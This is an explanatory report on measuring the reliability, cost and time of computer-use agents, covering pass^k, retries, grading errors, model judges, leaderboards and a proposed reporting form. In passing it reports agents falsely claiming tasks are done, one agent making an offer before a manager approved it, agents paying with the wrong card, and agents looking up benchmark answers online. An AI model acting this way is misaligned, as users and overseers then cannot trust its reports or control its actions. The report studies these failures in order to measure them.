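pass@k = the average over tasks of 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

For example, suppose an agent tries three tasks four times each. It renames a file four times out of four, books a table three times out of four, and never cancels an order. Its average success rate is 7 out of 12, or 58%. Each task's four runs can be paired in six ways, which gives 18 pairs in total. Both runs succeed in all six pairs for the file, three for the table and none for the order, so pass^2 is 9 out of 18, or 50%. At least one run succeeds in every pair for the file and the table, but in none for the order, so pass@2 is 12 out of 18, or 67%.

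Pass^k gets stricter as *k* grows. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task would have a pass^10 of 35%, so Agent S3's 36% doesn't mean that it usually fails on the other tasks. The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. In one setting of *Bank-World* (2026), a test of 25 banking tasks with eight attempts at each, a Gemini model solved 76% of the tasks at least once and Claude Opus solved 68%. But Opus succeeded on all eight attempts for 24% of the tasks, and Gemini did so for none.

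### Why the same agent gets different results

A language model normally picks each token at random from several likely ones, and this randomness seems an obvious cause of the variation between runs. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested this by making three small models always choose the most likely token. In separate experiments with larger models, they changed the desktop's appearance or rewrote the instructions more clearly.

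| Change | Model | Solved in all three runs: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| No random choice of tokens | Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.2% | 16.6% |
| | OpenCUA | 12.5% | 18.0% |
| | UI-TARS-1.5 | 15.2% | 20.5% |
| Different-looking desktop | GPT-5 (Agent S3) | 45.4% | 41.6% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 55.7% |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 35.7% | 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | GPT-5 (Agent S3) | 45.4% | 57.6% |
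| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% |

Removing the randomness helped two models and hurt the third. Even then, UI-TARS-1.5 succeeded in 29.0% of its runs but solved only 20.5% of the tasks all three times. The remaining variation presumably comes from the computer itself, for example when a window opens slightly later and the agent sees a different screenshot.

The altered desktops had a different wallpaper, cursor size, dock position, icon set or time zone. Of the three declines, only Claude's was statistically significant. The researchers call all the changes cosmetic, though a different time zone also changes the clock. A developer who tests an agent on one standard desktop may therefore get a better result than users will.

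The clearer instructions made the largest difference for GPT-5. One original task was to make Times New Roman "the default font". The agent changed the default for the open document, but the checking script tested for a change to the whole program. Many users would phrase a request just as loosely, so this kind of failure would also occur in real use, though an agent could avoid it by asking which default the user meant. The rewritten instructions also drew on the checking scripts, so they gave the agent more help than most users could.

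### What a retry buys

The formula for expected time to a correct result assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt. This table compares the results of repeated runs with the results expected if every task had the same chance of success.

| Agent and tasks | Average success | At least once: predicted | Actual | Every time: predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent S3 with GPT-5, OSWorld, 10 runs | 57.6% | over 99.9% | 78% | 0.4% | 36% |
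| Gemini 3 Flash, WebArena shopping, 3 runs | 47.8% | 86% | 54% | 11% | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, simulated office work, 3 runs | 68.2% | 97% | 84% | 32% | 50% |

The average for Agent S3 comes from a separate set of three runs. The shopping results are from *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), and the office results are from *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026). In all three tests, retries solved far fewer additional tasks than one would expect from the average success rate.

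Retrying failed tasks helps less than the average success rate suggests, because some tasks are much harder for the agent than others and the hard ones make up most of the failures. Huang (2026) gives a simple example in *The Retry Tax*, where half of the tasks have a 90% chance of success and the other half have a 10% chance. The first attempt completes half of all tasks, but nine in ten of those remaining are hard. A second attempt at the remaining tasks raises the total to only 59%, whereas it would reach 75% if every task had a 50% chance.

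Huang also calculated the cost of retrying from recorded runs of a coding agent on 500 tasks. One attempt completed 59.7% of them, and up to four attempts completed 70.0%. The average cost per completed task rose from $0.70 to $1.32, but the additional completions cost much more than the average: about $3 each on the second attempt and about $10 each on the fourth. These figures assume that something reliably detects each failure at no cost.

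Telling the agent what went wrong helps more than just asking it to try again. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues told the GPT-5 agent up to five times that it had failed, its success rate rose from 57.6% to 64.5%. With specific feedback from a simulated user, it reached 73.0%. The simulated user knew what the checking script tested for, so a real user's feedback might help less.

Retrying a task cannot undo some mistakes. Barres and colleagues had agents work through a simulated office day with simulated coworkers, using tools to send messages and edit files rather than operating a screen. In one task, GPT-6.2 Astra had to deal with an advertiser whose television slot had disappeared. In two of its three runs, it offered the advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had approved it. It tried to withdraw one offer, but the advertiser had already received it. The researchers kept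 only tasks that at least one of four models had failed during development, so agents would probably do better on ordinary office work.

### How precise one pass through a benchmark is

Getting the same total when a benchmark is rerun does not prove that the figure is precise, because changes in individual task outcomes can cancel out. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini, working from screenshots, passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two runs, yet 17.3% of the tasks, about 48, had a different outcome the second time. About 24 changed in each direction.

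The total is also uncertain because the benchmark contains only a sample of the tasks that the tester could have chosen. For a success rate *p* on *n* tasks, each run once, the usual 95% margin is

Margin of error = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Agent-E's 73.1% success rate on 643 tasks therefore has a margin of error of about 3.4 points either way. For a single website with 43 tasks, the margin at the same success rate would be about 13 points. Neither margin accounts for a change in the kind of task, which can affect the success rate much more. For example, Agent-E scored 28.0% in the test by Xue et al.

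Running the same tasks again barely reduces the margin of error in a success rate. On the 187 WebArena shopping tasks, Gemini 3 Flash's success rate has a margin of error of about 7.2 points if the agent runs each task once. Running each task three times reduces it only to about 6.8, because 165 of the tasks had the same outcome every time. Running three times as many tasks once each would take the same number of runs and reduce it to 4.1. Repeated runs are still needed to find out which tasks the agent completes only some of the time.

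The useful way to compare two agents on the same tasks is to count the tasks that only one of them solved. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, tested GPT-5.5 on 165 tasks with and without written guidance. The agent solved 63 tasks with guidance and 57 without it, including 20 that it solved only with guidance and 14 that it solved only without it. McNemar's test, which Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also used, squares the difference between the last two counts and divides by their sum: (20 − 14)² ÷ (20 + 14), or about 1.1. The result would have to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the six-task advantage could easily be due to chance.

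A tester who sees no failures of some kind, such as deleted files, can still estimate how common they might be. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on *p* of about 3 ÷ *n*. An agent that deletes nothing in 52 runs could still delete something in up to about 6% of runs. Agent-E had no oblivious failures in about 41 runs on Google Maps, but the true rate could have been as high as 7%.

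To show with 95% confidence that an agent makes a wrong payment less than once in 1,000 runs, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without a wrong payment. The runs must be independent and resemble real use. Ten runs of each of five tasks provide much less evidence than one run of each of 50 tasks, because an agent that never deletes files on one task may delete them on another.

### Whether agents have become more reliable

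Consistency between runs is only part of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four dimensions, with twelve measures in total, using ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous.

| Dimension | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have similar outcomes, actions and costs |
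| Robustness | How much success falls after a tool failure, a change in data format or a reworded instruction |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the consequences are |

Researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each model attempted every task five times using tools. Overall reliability improved only slightly over that period, much less than accuracy did. It rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The overall score leaves out safety because an average could hide a rare disaster.

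This finding is less discouraging than it sounds because of how consistency is scored. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs on a task, its score for that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that fails all five runs scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds. If a newer model succeeds three times out of five, it scores only 0.04, although its user is better off than with the agent that always failed. The measure is useful for comparing agents with similar success rates, but a low score can reflect progress on tasks that were previously impossible.

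After each task, the agent reported how confident it was. In recent models, average confidence was closer to the actual success rate. But on GAIA, confidence had become no better at distinguishing correct from incorrect results, and in some of the newest models it had become worse. If an agent succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence, its confidence is accurate on average, but its user still can't tell which "done" reports to check.

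Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. Agents looked more overconfident on the full set than on the corrected one. An agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

### Correct work that scripts reject

OSWorld has similar errors. One of its tasks asks for the addresses of five self-service visa machines in Shenzhen, but the grading script accepts only a document with three. Agents failed all three runs with the original instruction. After Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote it to ask for three addresses, agents succeeded every time.

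*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* estimates how common such errors are. The researchers reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. They judged that the agent had done the task correctly in 16 runs (10.7%) and that the task itself was broken in 7 (4.7%). In total, 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, with a 95% range of 10% to 22%. In one run, an agent correctly listed five book recommendations, but WebArena's script rejected the answer. In another, an OSWorld task asked for the battery level on a virtual machine that had no battery data.

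The error rate was 21.7% on WebArena and 17.5% on OSWorld. The researchers found no errors in 24 runs on WorkArena, a set of office tasks whose scripts inspect database records. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, WorkArena's true error rate could still be as high as about 12%.

Reviewers also disagree. Two models and two groups of people separately reviewed a subset of 104 runs that included all the difficult cases, and their estimates of the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 8% to 20%. The two models identified 14 and 10 wrongly rejected runs when they could see screenshots, but only 8 and 6 when they could not.

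The researchers then classified the 122 genuine failures by the earliest mistake that made the run fail.

| Stage | Share of failures | Types of mistake (number of runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 35.2% | Replanned without finding a new approach (20); ignored a requirement (18); relied on a feature that didn't exist (5) |
| Acting | 13.9% | Chose the wrong control or position (9); gave a tool invalid input (6); lost earlier information (2) |
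| Checking | 39.3% | Repeated an action that had no effect (36); stopped too early (8); missed or botched a check (4) |
| Other or unclear | 11.5% | (14) |

A run in which the agent keeps repeating itself can be classed as a planning or a checking mistake. Under the codebook, it is a planning mistake if the agent can't think of an alternative, and a checking mistake if the agent doesn't notice that its action had no effect. In one run, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page continued to show "No Results". The distinction is hard to apply, and the two models' labels for the type of mistake agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.41). Moving three runs from checking to planning would reverse the order of the two stages.

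Wrong rejections can also distort comparisons. Without written guidance, raising GPT-5.5's step limit from 15 to 25 seemed to lower its score from 29.7% to 26.1%. After Gan and colleagues reviewed the rejected runs, the two scores were almost equal, at 35.2% and 34.5%. Across four settings, the script missed between 15.5% and 24.6% of successes.

Gan and colleagues reviewed only recorded failures, so their corrections could only raise the scores. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an audit of OSWorld-Verified that also covered recorded successes. The auditors found no runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had been wrongly passed. One annotator found 37 correct runs that the scripts had rejected and another found 35, each equal to about a tenth of the benchmark's tasks.

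Such errors matter more as agents improve. Suppose a grading script rejects 5% of correct runs and accepts no incorrect ones. If an agent succeeds half the time, about 5% of its recorded failures are really successes. If it succeeds 95% of the time, about 49% are. A developer looking through those failures for things to fix would spend about half their time on runs that had succeeded.

Scripts can also pass incorrect work. If a task prescribes a method, a script that checks only the final file will pass an agent that took a forbidden shortcut. Machine-written scripts may be even less reliable. In *SCALECUA* (2026), their verdicts matched those of expert reviewers on 82.5% of 160 runs, and the errors included both wrong passes and wrong rejections.

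### Failed work that model judges accept

Model judges often pass runs that failed. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges with human graders. The standard WebVoyager judge passed at least 45% of failed runs, and WebJudge, a later design by Xue et al., passed at least 22%. If a judge passed 45% of failed runs and every correct run, an agent that succeeded half the time would score 72.5%.

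Xue and colleagues suspected that the WebVoyager judge had inflated some developers' published scores by accepting agents' false claims. They also found that the judge's verdicts matched people's less often as runs grew longer, so it is a poor choice for long tasks. An overall agreement rate can hide such problems, as it did for GPT-5.4's few successes on ClawBench.

The evidence against a false claim may appear well before the end of the run. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes an agent that recorded three video clips when the user had asked for one, and two judges passed it. In another run, a map 18 steps before the end showed a closer park than the one the agent had chosen, but two of three judges missed it.

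Written criteria help automated judges catch failed runs. When Barres and colleagues asked five models to grade runs of office tasks without the tasks' checklists, four of the models missed more than half of the failures. Rosset and colleagues built a judge that first writes a list of requirements without seeing the run, then looks for the screenshots most relevant to each requirement. It passed only 1% to 8% of failed runs. The team measured this on its own test set, so a developer should check a sample of the judge's verdicts before relying on it for a different product.

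### How a wrong verdict changes the other figures

A wrong verdict also puts a run's time, cost and final message in the wrong group. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60 of 100 runs, taking two minutes on average, and fails in the other 40, taking six. It reports 20 of the failures as failures and the other 20 as done. The table shows what a tester would report with correct verdicts, with a script that rejects six correct runs, and with a model judge that accepts 12 of the false "done" messages.

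| Measure | Correct verdicts | Script rejects 6 correct runs | Judge passes 12 failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 60% | 54% | 72% |
| Average successful run | 2.0 min | 2.0 min | 2.7 min |
| Average failed run | 6.0 min | 5.5 min | 6.0 min |
| Total time per completed task | 6.0 min | 6.7 min | 5.0 min |
| Oblivious failures | 20 | 26 | 8 |
| "Done" reports that are wrong | 25% | 32.5% | 10% |

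The script understates how often the agent's reports of success are true, because it counts six true reports as false. The model judge does more harm, because it greatly overstates how reliable the agent's "done" reports are.

Broken tasks also distort the time figures. If a machine has no battery data, an agent that says it can't read the battery level is right, but the benchmark records a failure. If the agent spends ten minutes looking first, those minutes raise the average time for failed runs. A tester might then set a shorter time limit to fix a problem the benchmark caused.

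Repeated runs don't remove these grading errors, because a faulty grading script usually gives the same wrong result every time. Some of the 22% of tasks that Agent S3 never solved may therefore have faulty checks. On the Shenzhen task, an agent that supplied the five addresses the user asked for would fail all ten runs.

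## What laboratories, leaderboards and deployers publish

Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University warned in 2024 that testing only accuracy encourages developers to build needlessly costly agents. Agent-E's developers took one of their objections to success rates from this warning. When agents are ranked by score alone, a developer can move up the ranking by paying for more attempts.

On the OSWorld-Verified leaderboard, Agent S3 with GPT-5 averages 62.6% over ten runs of the benchmark. A version that attempts every task ten times and selects one attempt scores 69.9%. If ten attempts cost ten times as much as one, each completed task costs about nine times as much with this version. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the benchmark team's official results, marks the version as using several attempts but has no column for cost.

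### Accuracy against cost

The Princeton group later built a leaderboard that shows both. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks of web browsing, programming, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000.

The results page for *Browser-Use*, one of the harnesses tested, includes the 300 live-website tasks on which Xue and colleagues tested Agent-E. The table below shows five of the models, and its last column is the total cost divided by the number of completed tasks.

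| Model | Accuracy | Total cost | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0% | $1,577 | $13.14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.3% | $237 | $2.17 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 32.3% | $37 | $0.38 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 32.0% | $736 | $7.67 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.0% | $9 | $0.10 |

Claude Sonnet 4 completed 33 more tasks than Gemini 2.0 Flash and cost $1,568 more, or about $48 for each extra task. Newer models have replaced all five, but a list of accuracies alone would still not show a cost difference like this.

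For each benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues plot accuracy against cost and draw the Pareto frontier, a line through the runs that give the highest accuracy for a given budget. The line also covers mixtures, since a developer could send 30% of tasks to one agent and 70% to another. An agent below the line is worse value than some combination of the others. The most expensive run was on the frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks. Higher reasoning effort left accuracy unchanged or lowered it in 21 of 36 comparisons.

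The harness affected the cost as much as the model did. With a different harness, SeeAct, GPT-5 cost $171 on the same website tasks and came within about two percentage points of Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy. With Browser-Use, GPT-5 cost more than four times as much and scored 32%. Someone choosing a model from the table above could easily reject GPT-5 because of the harness it ran in.

Dollar figures also go out of date. The price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release, so Kapoor and colleagues publish token counts too. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in one of eight benchmarks when measured by cost, but in three when measured by tokens.

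Their leaderboard leaves out time. They ran the tests on hundreds of machines at once, which cut the length of an evaluation from weeks to hours. But providers limit how many requests a customer can send, so the recorded times could include delays that an ordinary user would not experience.

### Minutes per task

Steel, a vendor that tracks published scores, lists OSWorld 2.0 results from most of the large developers. Only the notes on OpenAI's results include a run time, and they refer to the company's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.

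These times come from "latency simulations", a term OpenAI does not define. It normally means estimating a run's duration from the number of tokens, the model's usual speed and the delays of its tools, instead of timing the run. Busy servers do not distort such an estimate, but its accuracy depends on its assumptions about waiting, and pauses in the harness can take up a large part of a real run.

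OpenAI used only the tasks that work without internet access, according to a footnote. The 72.6% score includes partial credit for unfinished work and is the best result across all effort settings.

Astra's 40 minutes can be compared only loosely with the 1.6 hours that a skilled person typically needs, because the human figure is a median for all 108 tasks, whereas OpenAI's figure for Astra covers a subset and may be a mean. More importantly, Astra's time includes runs that left part of the work undone. Other systems with similar partial scores fully completed about 30% of the tasks. If Astra did the same, its 40 minutes per attempt would come to about 2 hours and 13 minutes per completed task, which is longer than the human median.

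OpenAI also reports that tasks on another benchmark, Mind2Web, finish 1.9 times as fast as before. That gain reflects both the new model and an updated harness, so a developer who uses Astra in a different harness may not get all of it. OpenAI also offers a fast mode, in which Astra runs up to twice as fast for twice the price, so a published time is hard to interpret unless the mode is reported with it.

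Information about model calls is even scarcer. *Sai tops OSWorld 2.0*, published by Sai's maker, Simular, compares three agents on one task, reaching a target score in Chrome's dinosaur game. All three succeeded, but Sai needed 23 model turns, GPT-5.6 Sol 46 and Claude Opus 4.7 201. Sai had written a program that watched the screen and made the dinosaur jump without further calls to the model. The comparison illustrates why calls matter, but Simular chose the task, and one game can't represent 108 workflows.

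### What goes wrong

Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search logs from four benchmarks for particular kinds of behaviour, then checked a sample of its findings themselves. They found, for example, that some agents paid with the wrong credit card when booking flights. They point out that web benchmarks give zero to both an agent that declines to answer and one that leaks the user's card details.

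Accuracy scores can penalise an agent for being careful. AssistantBench's instructions tell agents on this web benchmark not to guess. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the right information but declined to answer because it wasn't sure it had enough, while other agents gained accuracy by guessing from common patterns. The harness also prompted agents for an answer in every case, and when some explained why they were abstaining, the explanation was graded as a wrong answer. Opus 4.1 scored between 7% and 14% on this benchmark and o3 scored 39%, and some of that difference may reflect caution.

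Successful runs also had problems. In eight AssistantBench runs, agents found the benchmark's answers online. In roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, agents met an obstacle outside their control, such as a crashing browser or a missing file.

The leaderboard doesn't give the share of failures that the agents themselves reported, but the group has published all its logs, so other researchers could calculate it.

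OpenAI publishes some related figures, including scores from an internal test that uses computer tasks chosen to provoke harmful behaviour. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Without automatic review | With automatic review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% | – |

Automatic review, a safeguard in OpenAI's own products, checks an agent's actions before the agent carries them out. It prevented about four fifths of Sol's bad outcomes, but Astra had few to begin with. These figures measure the consequences of runs on tasks much more dangerous than ordinary ones, so they don't predict how often a customer's agent will do damage.

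Another internal test found that Astra made misleading claims about its own capabilities in 4.2% of cases, compared with 12.2% for Sol. This rate is close to what a user needs to know, but an agent can describe its abilities accurately and still report an unfinished spreadsheet as done. OpenAI's OSWorld 2.0 results don't include how often agents falsely report a task as done.

### What the OSWorld leaderboards record

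The official results for OSWorld-Verified, as Yutori reproduced them in August 2026, list each agent's success rate, step limit, number of runs and standard deviation across runs. They also show whether the agent could run code or read a text description of the screen, but they have no column for time. Intelligence Indeed's agent, which can run code, had the highest score, at 90.2%. Claude Fable 5 scored highest among models that worked only through the visible interface, at 86.0%.

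The step limit is one of the most useful fields. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. These scores give a rough completion curve, measured in steps instead of minutes. Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve when the limit rose from 50 steps (43.9%) to 100 (41.4%).

Nine of the ten highest entries for interface-only models are each based on a single run, but the table gives them a standard deviation of 0.0. A single run can't show variation, so a blank would be more accurate than a zero, which readers might take as evidence that the agent is perfectly consistent.

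Comparing old scores with new ones is also risky. According to the research group Epoch AI, OSWorld's maintainers changed most of the instructions and grading scripts in July 2025 and later changed another 10% of the instructions. Fixing broken tasks makes a benchmark fairer, but it also raises scores even if the agents haven't improved.

The results for OSWorld 2.0 are more detailed. Epoch AI charts the share of tasks that each agent fully completed within 500 steps. Its downloadable data add the partial score, reasoning and tool settings, step limit and estimated cost. Steel instead ranks agents by partial score and describes how each developer obtained its result. This table shows some of the leading entries; a dash means that Steel lists no full-completion rate.

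| System | Tested by | Partial score | Fully completed | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 77.9% | 41.7% | Modified tasks and grading |
| Sai | Simular | 73.0% | 28.3% | $15.70 per task |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 72.6% | – | Offline tasks; best effort setting |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 70.6% | – | Average of five runs |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 69.2% | – | Offline tasks; best of three runs |
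| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 68.3% | 31.4% | Maximum effort |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta's own harness |

The order of these systems is weak evidence of which is best. Google reported the best of three runs and Anthropic the average of five, so Google's model would score higher even if the two were equally good. The offline tasks may also be easier or harder than the full set. OpenAI published a score of 62.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol at launch and 65.7% on the offline tasks. That 3.1-point difference is larger than the one between Sai and Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's test.

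Sai's partial score is six points higher than Muse Spark's, but Sai fully completed fewer tasks. With 108 tasks, the margin of error for a completion rate of about 30% is nearly nine points either way, so Sai, Muse Spark and Opus 5 could be equally likely to finish a task. Simular and Snorkel AI helped create the benchmark, and Simular was testing its own product.

Sai's entry is still helpful because it includes a cost of $15.70 per task, which works out to about $56 per fully completed task. The equivalent figure for Claude Opus 4.8 was $351 when the benchmark came out in June.

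Steel's notes on an older model show why a buyer should look at completion and cost together. At maximum effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 9 tasks with a partial score of 41.5%, and a full pass through the benchmark cost about $2,410. At medium effort, it completed 10 tasks with a partial score of 33.9%, and the cost was about $1,550. The one-task difference could easily be chance, but there's no sign that the extra $860 produced any more finished work.

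### Who reports what

The next table compares these sources with the 2024 Agent-E test and with ClawBench, the live-website test that reported separate times for successes and failures.

| Source | Success | Cost | Time per run | Time by outcome | Model calls | Failure type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E test | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Admitted or oblivious |
| ClawBench | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Tool calls | Causes, for one model |
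| Kapoor and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | Token counts | Log review on some benchmarks |
| OSWorld-Verified leaderboard | Yes | No | No | No | Step limit | No |
| OSWorld 2.0 data from Epoch AI | Full and partial | Estimated | No | No | Step limit | No |
| OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra | Partial | Token prices | Simulated | No | No | Separate safety tests |

Reporting cost has become fairly common since 2024, probably because a harness can calculate it from token counts and a price list. Measuring time properly requires running the agent under realistic conditions, and classifying failures requires someone to compare the agent's final message with what it did. The OSWorld 2.0 paper includes a review of failures, but for a leaderboard that accepts new results every month, someone would need to repeat that work for each result.

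### Users' votes on their own tasks

Unlike benchmarks, whose tasks are written by researchers, *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used tasks from ordinary users. A user set up a virtual desktop, for example by uploading a file or opening a website, and typed an instruction. Two anonymous agents then tried to carry it out on identical machines. The user watched recordings of both, chose the better agent or declared a tie, and marked whether each had done the task correctly.

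The study collected 2,201 usable votes from 1,058 people on 12 agents from 2024 and 2025. A statistical model turned the votes into a rating for each agent. For two agents whose ratings differ by *D*, the chance that a user prefers the higher-rated one is

Chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*D* ÷ 400))

Claude Sonnet 4 came first with a rating of 1,167, and CoAct-1, which can write and run code as well as click, came fifth with 1,043. The 124-point difference means users would prefer Claude in about 67% of comparisons between the two.

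CoAct-1 and Claude Sonnet 4 rank in opposite orders on OSWorld-Verified and in the Arena. With a limit of 100 steps, CoAct-1 scored 59.9% on OSWorld-Verified and Claude scored 41.4%. Users in the Arena judged 41.8% of CoAct-1's runs correct, compared with 52.0% of Claude's. CoAct-1 had only 110 votes, so chance could just about explain its ten-point deficit in the Arena, but it can't explain the disappearance of an 18-point lead.

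Wang and colleagues found that CoAct-1 often used code for jobs that needed only a few clicks, and that the resulting errors didn't appear in the recording. Users' instructions were short and vague, averaging about 17 words, and many of the tasks had no single right answer. An agent that does well on precisely worded tasks can struggle when it has to work out what the user wants.

Agents that asked the user one or two questions won more often than those that asked none, but those that asked many did worse. Like most benchmarks, the Agent-E test disabled questions.

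When both agents had done the task correctly, users in the study showed no consistent preference for the one that was faster or took fewer steps. But these users weren't waiting for work they needed. They had to judge both recordings before voting, so the faster agent saved them little or no time, and 821 of the 1,058 were paid participants. The finding suggests that people don't admire speed for its own sake, but a developer can't use it to predict how long a customer will wait for a hotel booking, so it seems to be weak evidence against reporting time.

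The Arena could also provide the missing figures on false reports. Its agents end a run with a signal such as DONE or FAIL, and the user then marks the result as correct or incorrect. The share of DONE signals on incorrect runs would show how often each agent wrongly reports success on tasks that people set. Wang and colleagues released their data but ranked the agents by preference and correctness.

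### Asana's browser agent

Companies that use agents in their products tend to report savings. OpenAI's *Asana cuts model costs 76x in browser tests with GPT-6.1 Sol* (October 9, 2026) describes how Asana, which makes work management software, used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, with GPT-6 Astra to find inefficiencies in its browser agent. It reports a 76-fold reduction in estimated model costs, browser runs that were five times as fast, and an average estimated cost of $0.47.

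OpenAI has a commercial interest in this account because it sells both the tool that found the savings and the model that runs the agent. The page also includes an invitation to contact its sales team. Asana, too, benefits from presenting its agent as cheap and fast.

Cross (2026) reports in a short news article, *How To Cut Browser Agent Costs 76x with Smart Cache Design*, that Asana made 144 test runs and cut the cost of one workflow from at least $36.21 per run to $0.47 with the same model. The main change was to how the agent used caching. The discount for cached input applies only if a new request begins exactly as the earlier one did. If a harness deletes the oldest screenshot before every call, the beginning changes each time and the discount is lost. Asana's agent now deletes screenshots 20 at a time, so the beginning stays the same for up to 19 calls in a row. After this change,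 the cache supplied 89% of the input.

Caching alone can't explain the 76-fold reduction, though Cross attributes the whole saving to it. If 89% of the input were free and the agent paid full price for the other 11%, the bill would fall only about nine-fold. The agent must also have sent much less input or paid a lower rate for it. A developer who copied only the caching method would probably save far less.

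None of the three headline figures is a success rate. This omission hardly affects the claim about cost, because even if the changes had halved the agent's success rate, each completed task would still cost 38 times less than before. It matters more for judging the quality of the work. Deleting old history lowered the number of completed tasks in the CarryOn experiments, and Asana's cheaper way of handling screenshots could do the same.

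OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* advises businesses to include employees' time, human review, retries and rework when they calculate the cost per completed task. For Asana's agent, model usage would probably be a small part of that cost. If an employee who costs $30 an hour spends two minutes checking each run, the check costs $1, more than twice as much as the model usage. The cheapest improvement might then be an agent whose reports people can trust without checking.

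### Failures after release

Very little is public about how often agents fail in customer use or what they tell customers. Benchmark results are a poor substitute because a released product runs under different conditions. OpenAI ran its evaluations of GPT-6 Astra in a research environment or through its developer interface and notes that the results may differ slightly from those in ChatGPT.

Astra's released version also has extra safety checks, which OpenAI acknowledges can slow, pause or stop legitimate work. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may have to review an action before the agent continues. In products that other developers build with the model, the task stops. OpenAI's announcement gives no figure for how often these interruptions happen, though the company should be able to count them, since the system that monitors the agent's actions also stops the run.

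## What a pre-deployment report should contain

Official guidance on what a report on an agent should include is not yet settled. NIST, the US standards agency, asked for comments by March 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its draft advice for testing language models and agents. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves agent tests out of its best-practice document and refers readers to other work, including the NIST draft and the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues.

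Some benchmarks already collect most of the necessary figures. *WebPageBench* (2026), a test of web agents with 152 tasks, reports each agent's verified score, steps, run time and cost, as well as the share of tasks the agent marked as complete. With three of the models, the harness OpenHands was the fastest, at 132 to 158 seconds per task, but also the most expensive, so a buyer who saw only one of those figures would misjudge it. The run times are averages over all tasks, so a buyer can't tell how long the failed tasks took.

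### The form

This form is based on evidence from the earlier tests. A field is essential if a buyer needs it to decide whether to use the agent and for which work.

| Field | What to report | Reason | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task set and date | The tasks, how the tester chose them, who ran the test and when | Results apply only to similar tasks | Essential |
| Agent and limits | Versions of the model and harness, effort setting, permissions, time and step limits | Changing any of these can change the results | Essential |
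| Runs per task | Number of runs, and how many repeated tasks had mixed outcomes | One run can't show consistency | Essential |
| Success | Share of runs fully completed, the 95% range and the grading method | Small samples and grading mistakes can mislead | Essential |
| Reports to the user | Self-aware failures, oblivious failures and runs with no final message | Users need to know how far to trust "done" | Essential |
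| Harmful side effects | Every unwanted lasting change, its severity and whether the user can undo it | An average can hide rare damage | Essential if the agent can change anything |
| Time | Median and 90th percentile for successes and for each type of failure | Users wait for failed runs too | Essential |
| Timeouts | Share of runs that a limit ended | Limits hide how long runs would have taken | Essential |
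| Tokens | Average new input, cached input and output, for successes and failures | Readers can recalculate the cost | Essential |
| Model calls | Average for successes and failures, including calls to helper models | Developers can find wasted work | Optional |
| Cost | Price list with its date, and cost per completed task | Someone pays for the failures | Essential |
| Human time | Minutes per task spent approving, checking, taking over and repairing | People's time can cost more than the model | Essential if people supervise the agent |
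| Causes of failure | The earliest mistake in each failed run | Developers can decide what to fix | Optional |
| Completion curve | Share of tasks completed by each point in time | Users may have a deadline | Optional |

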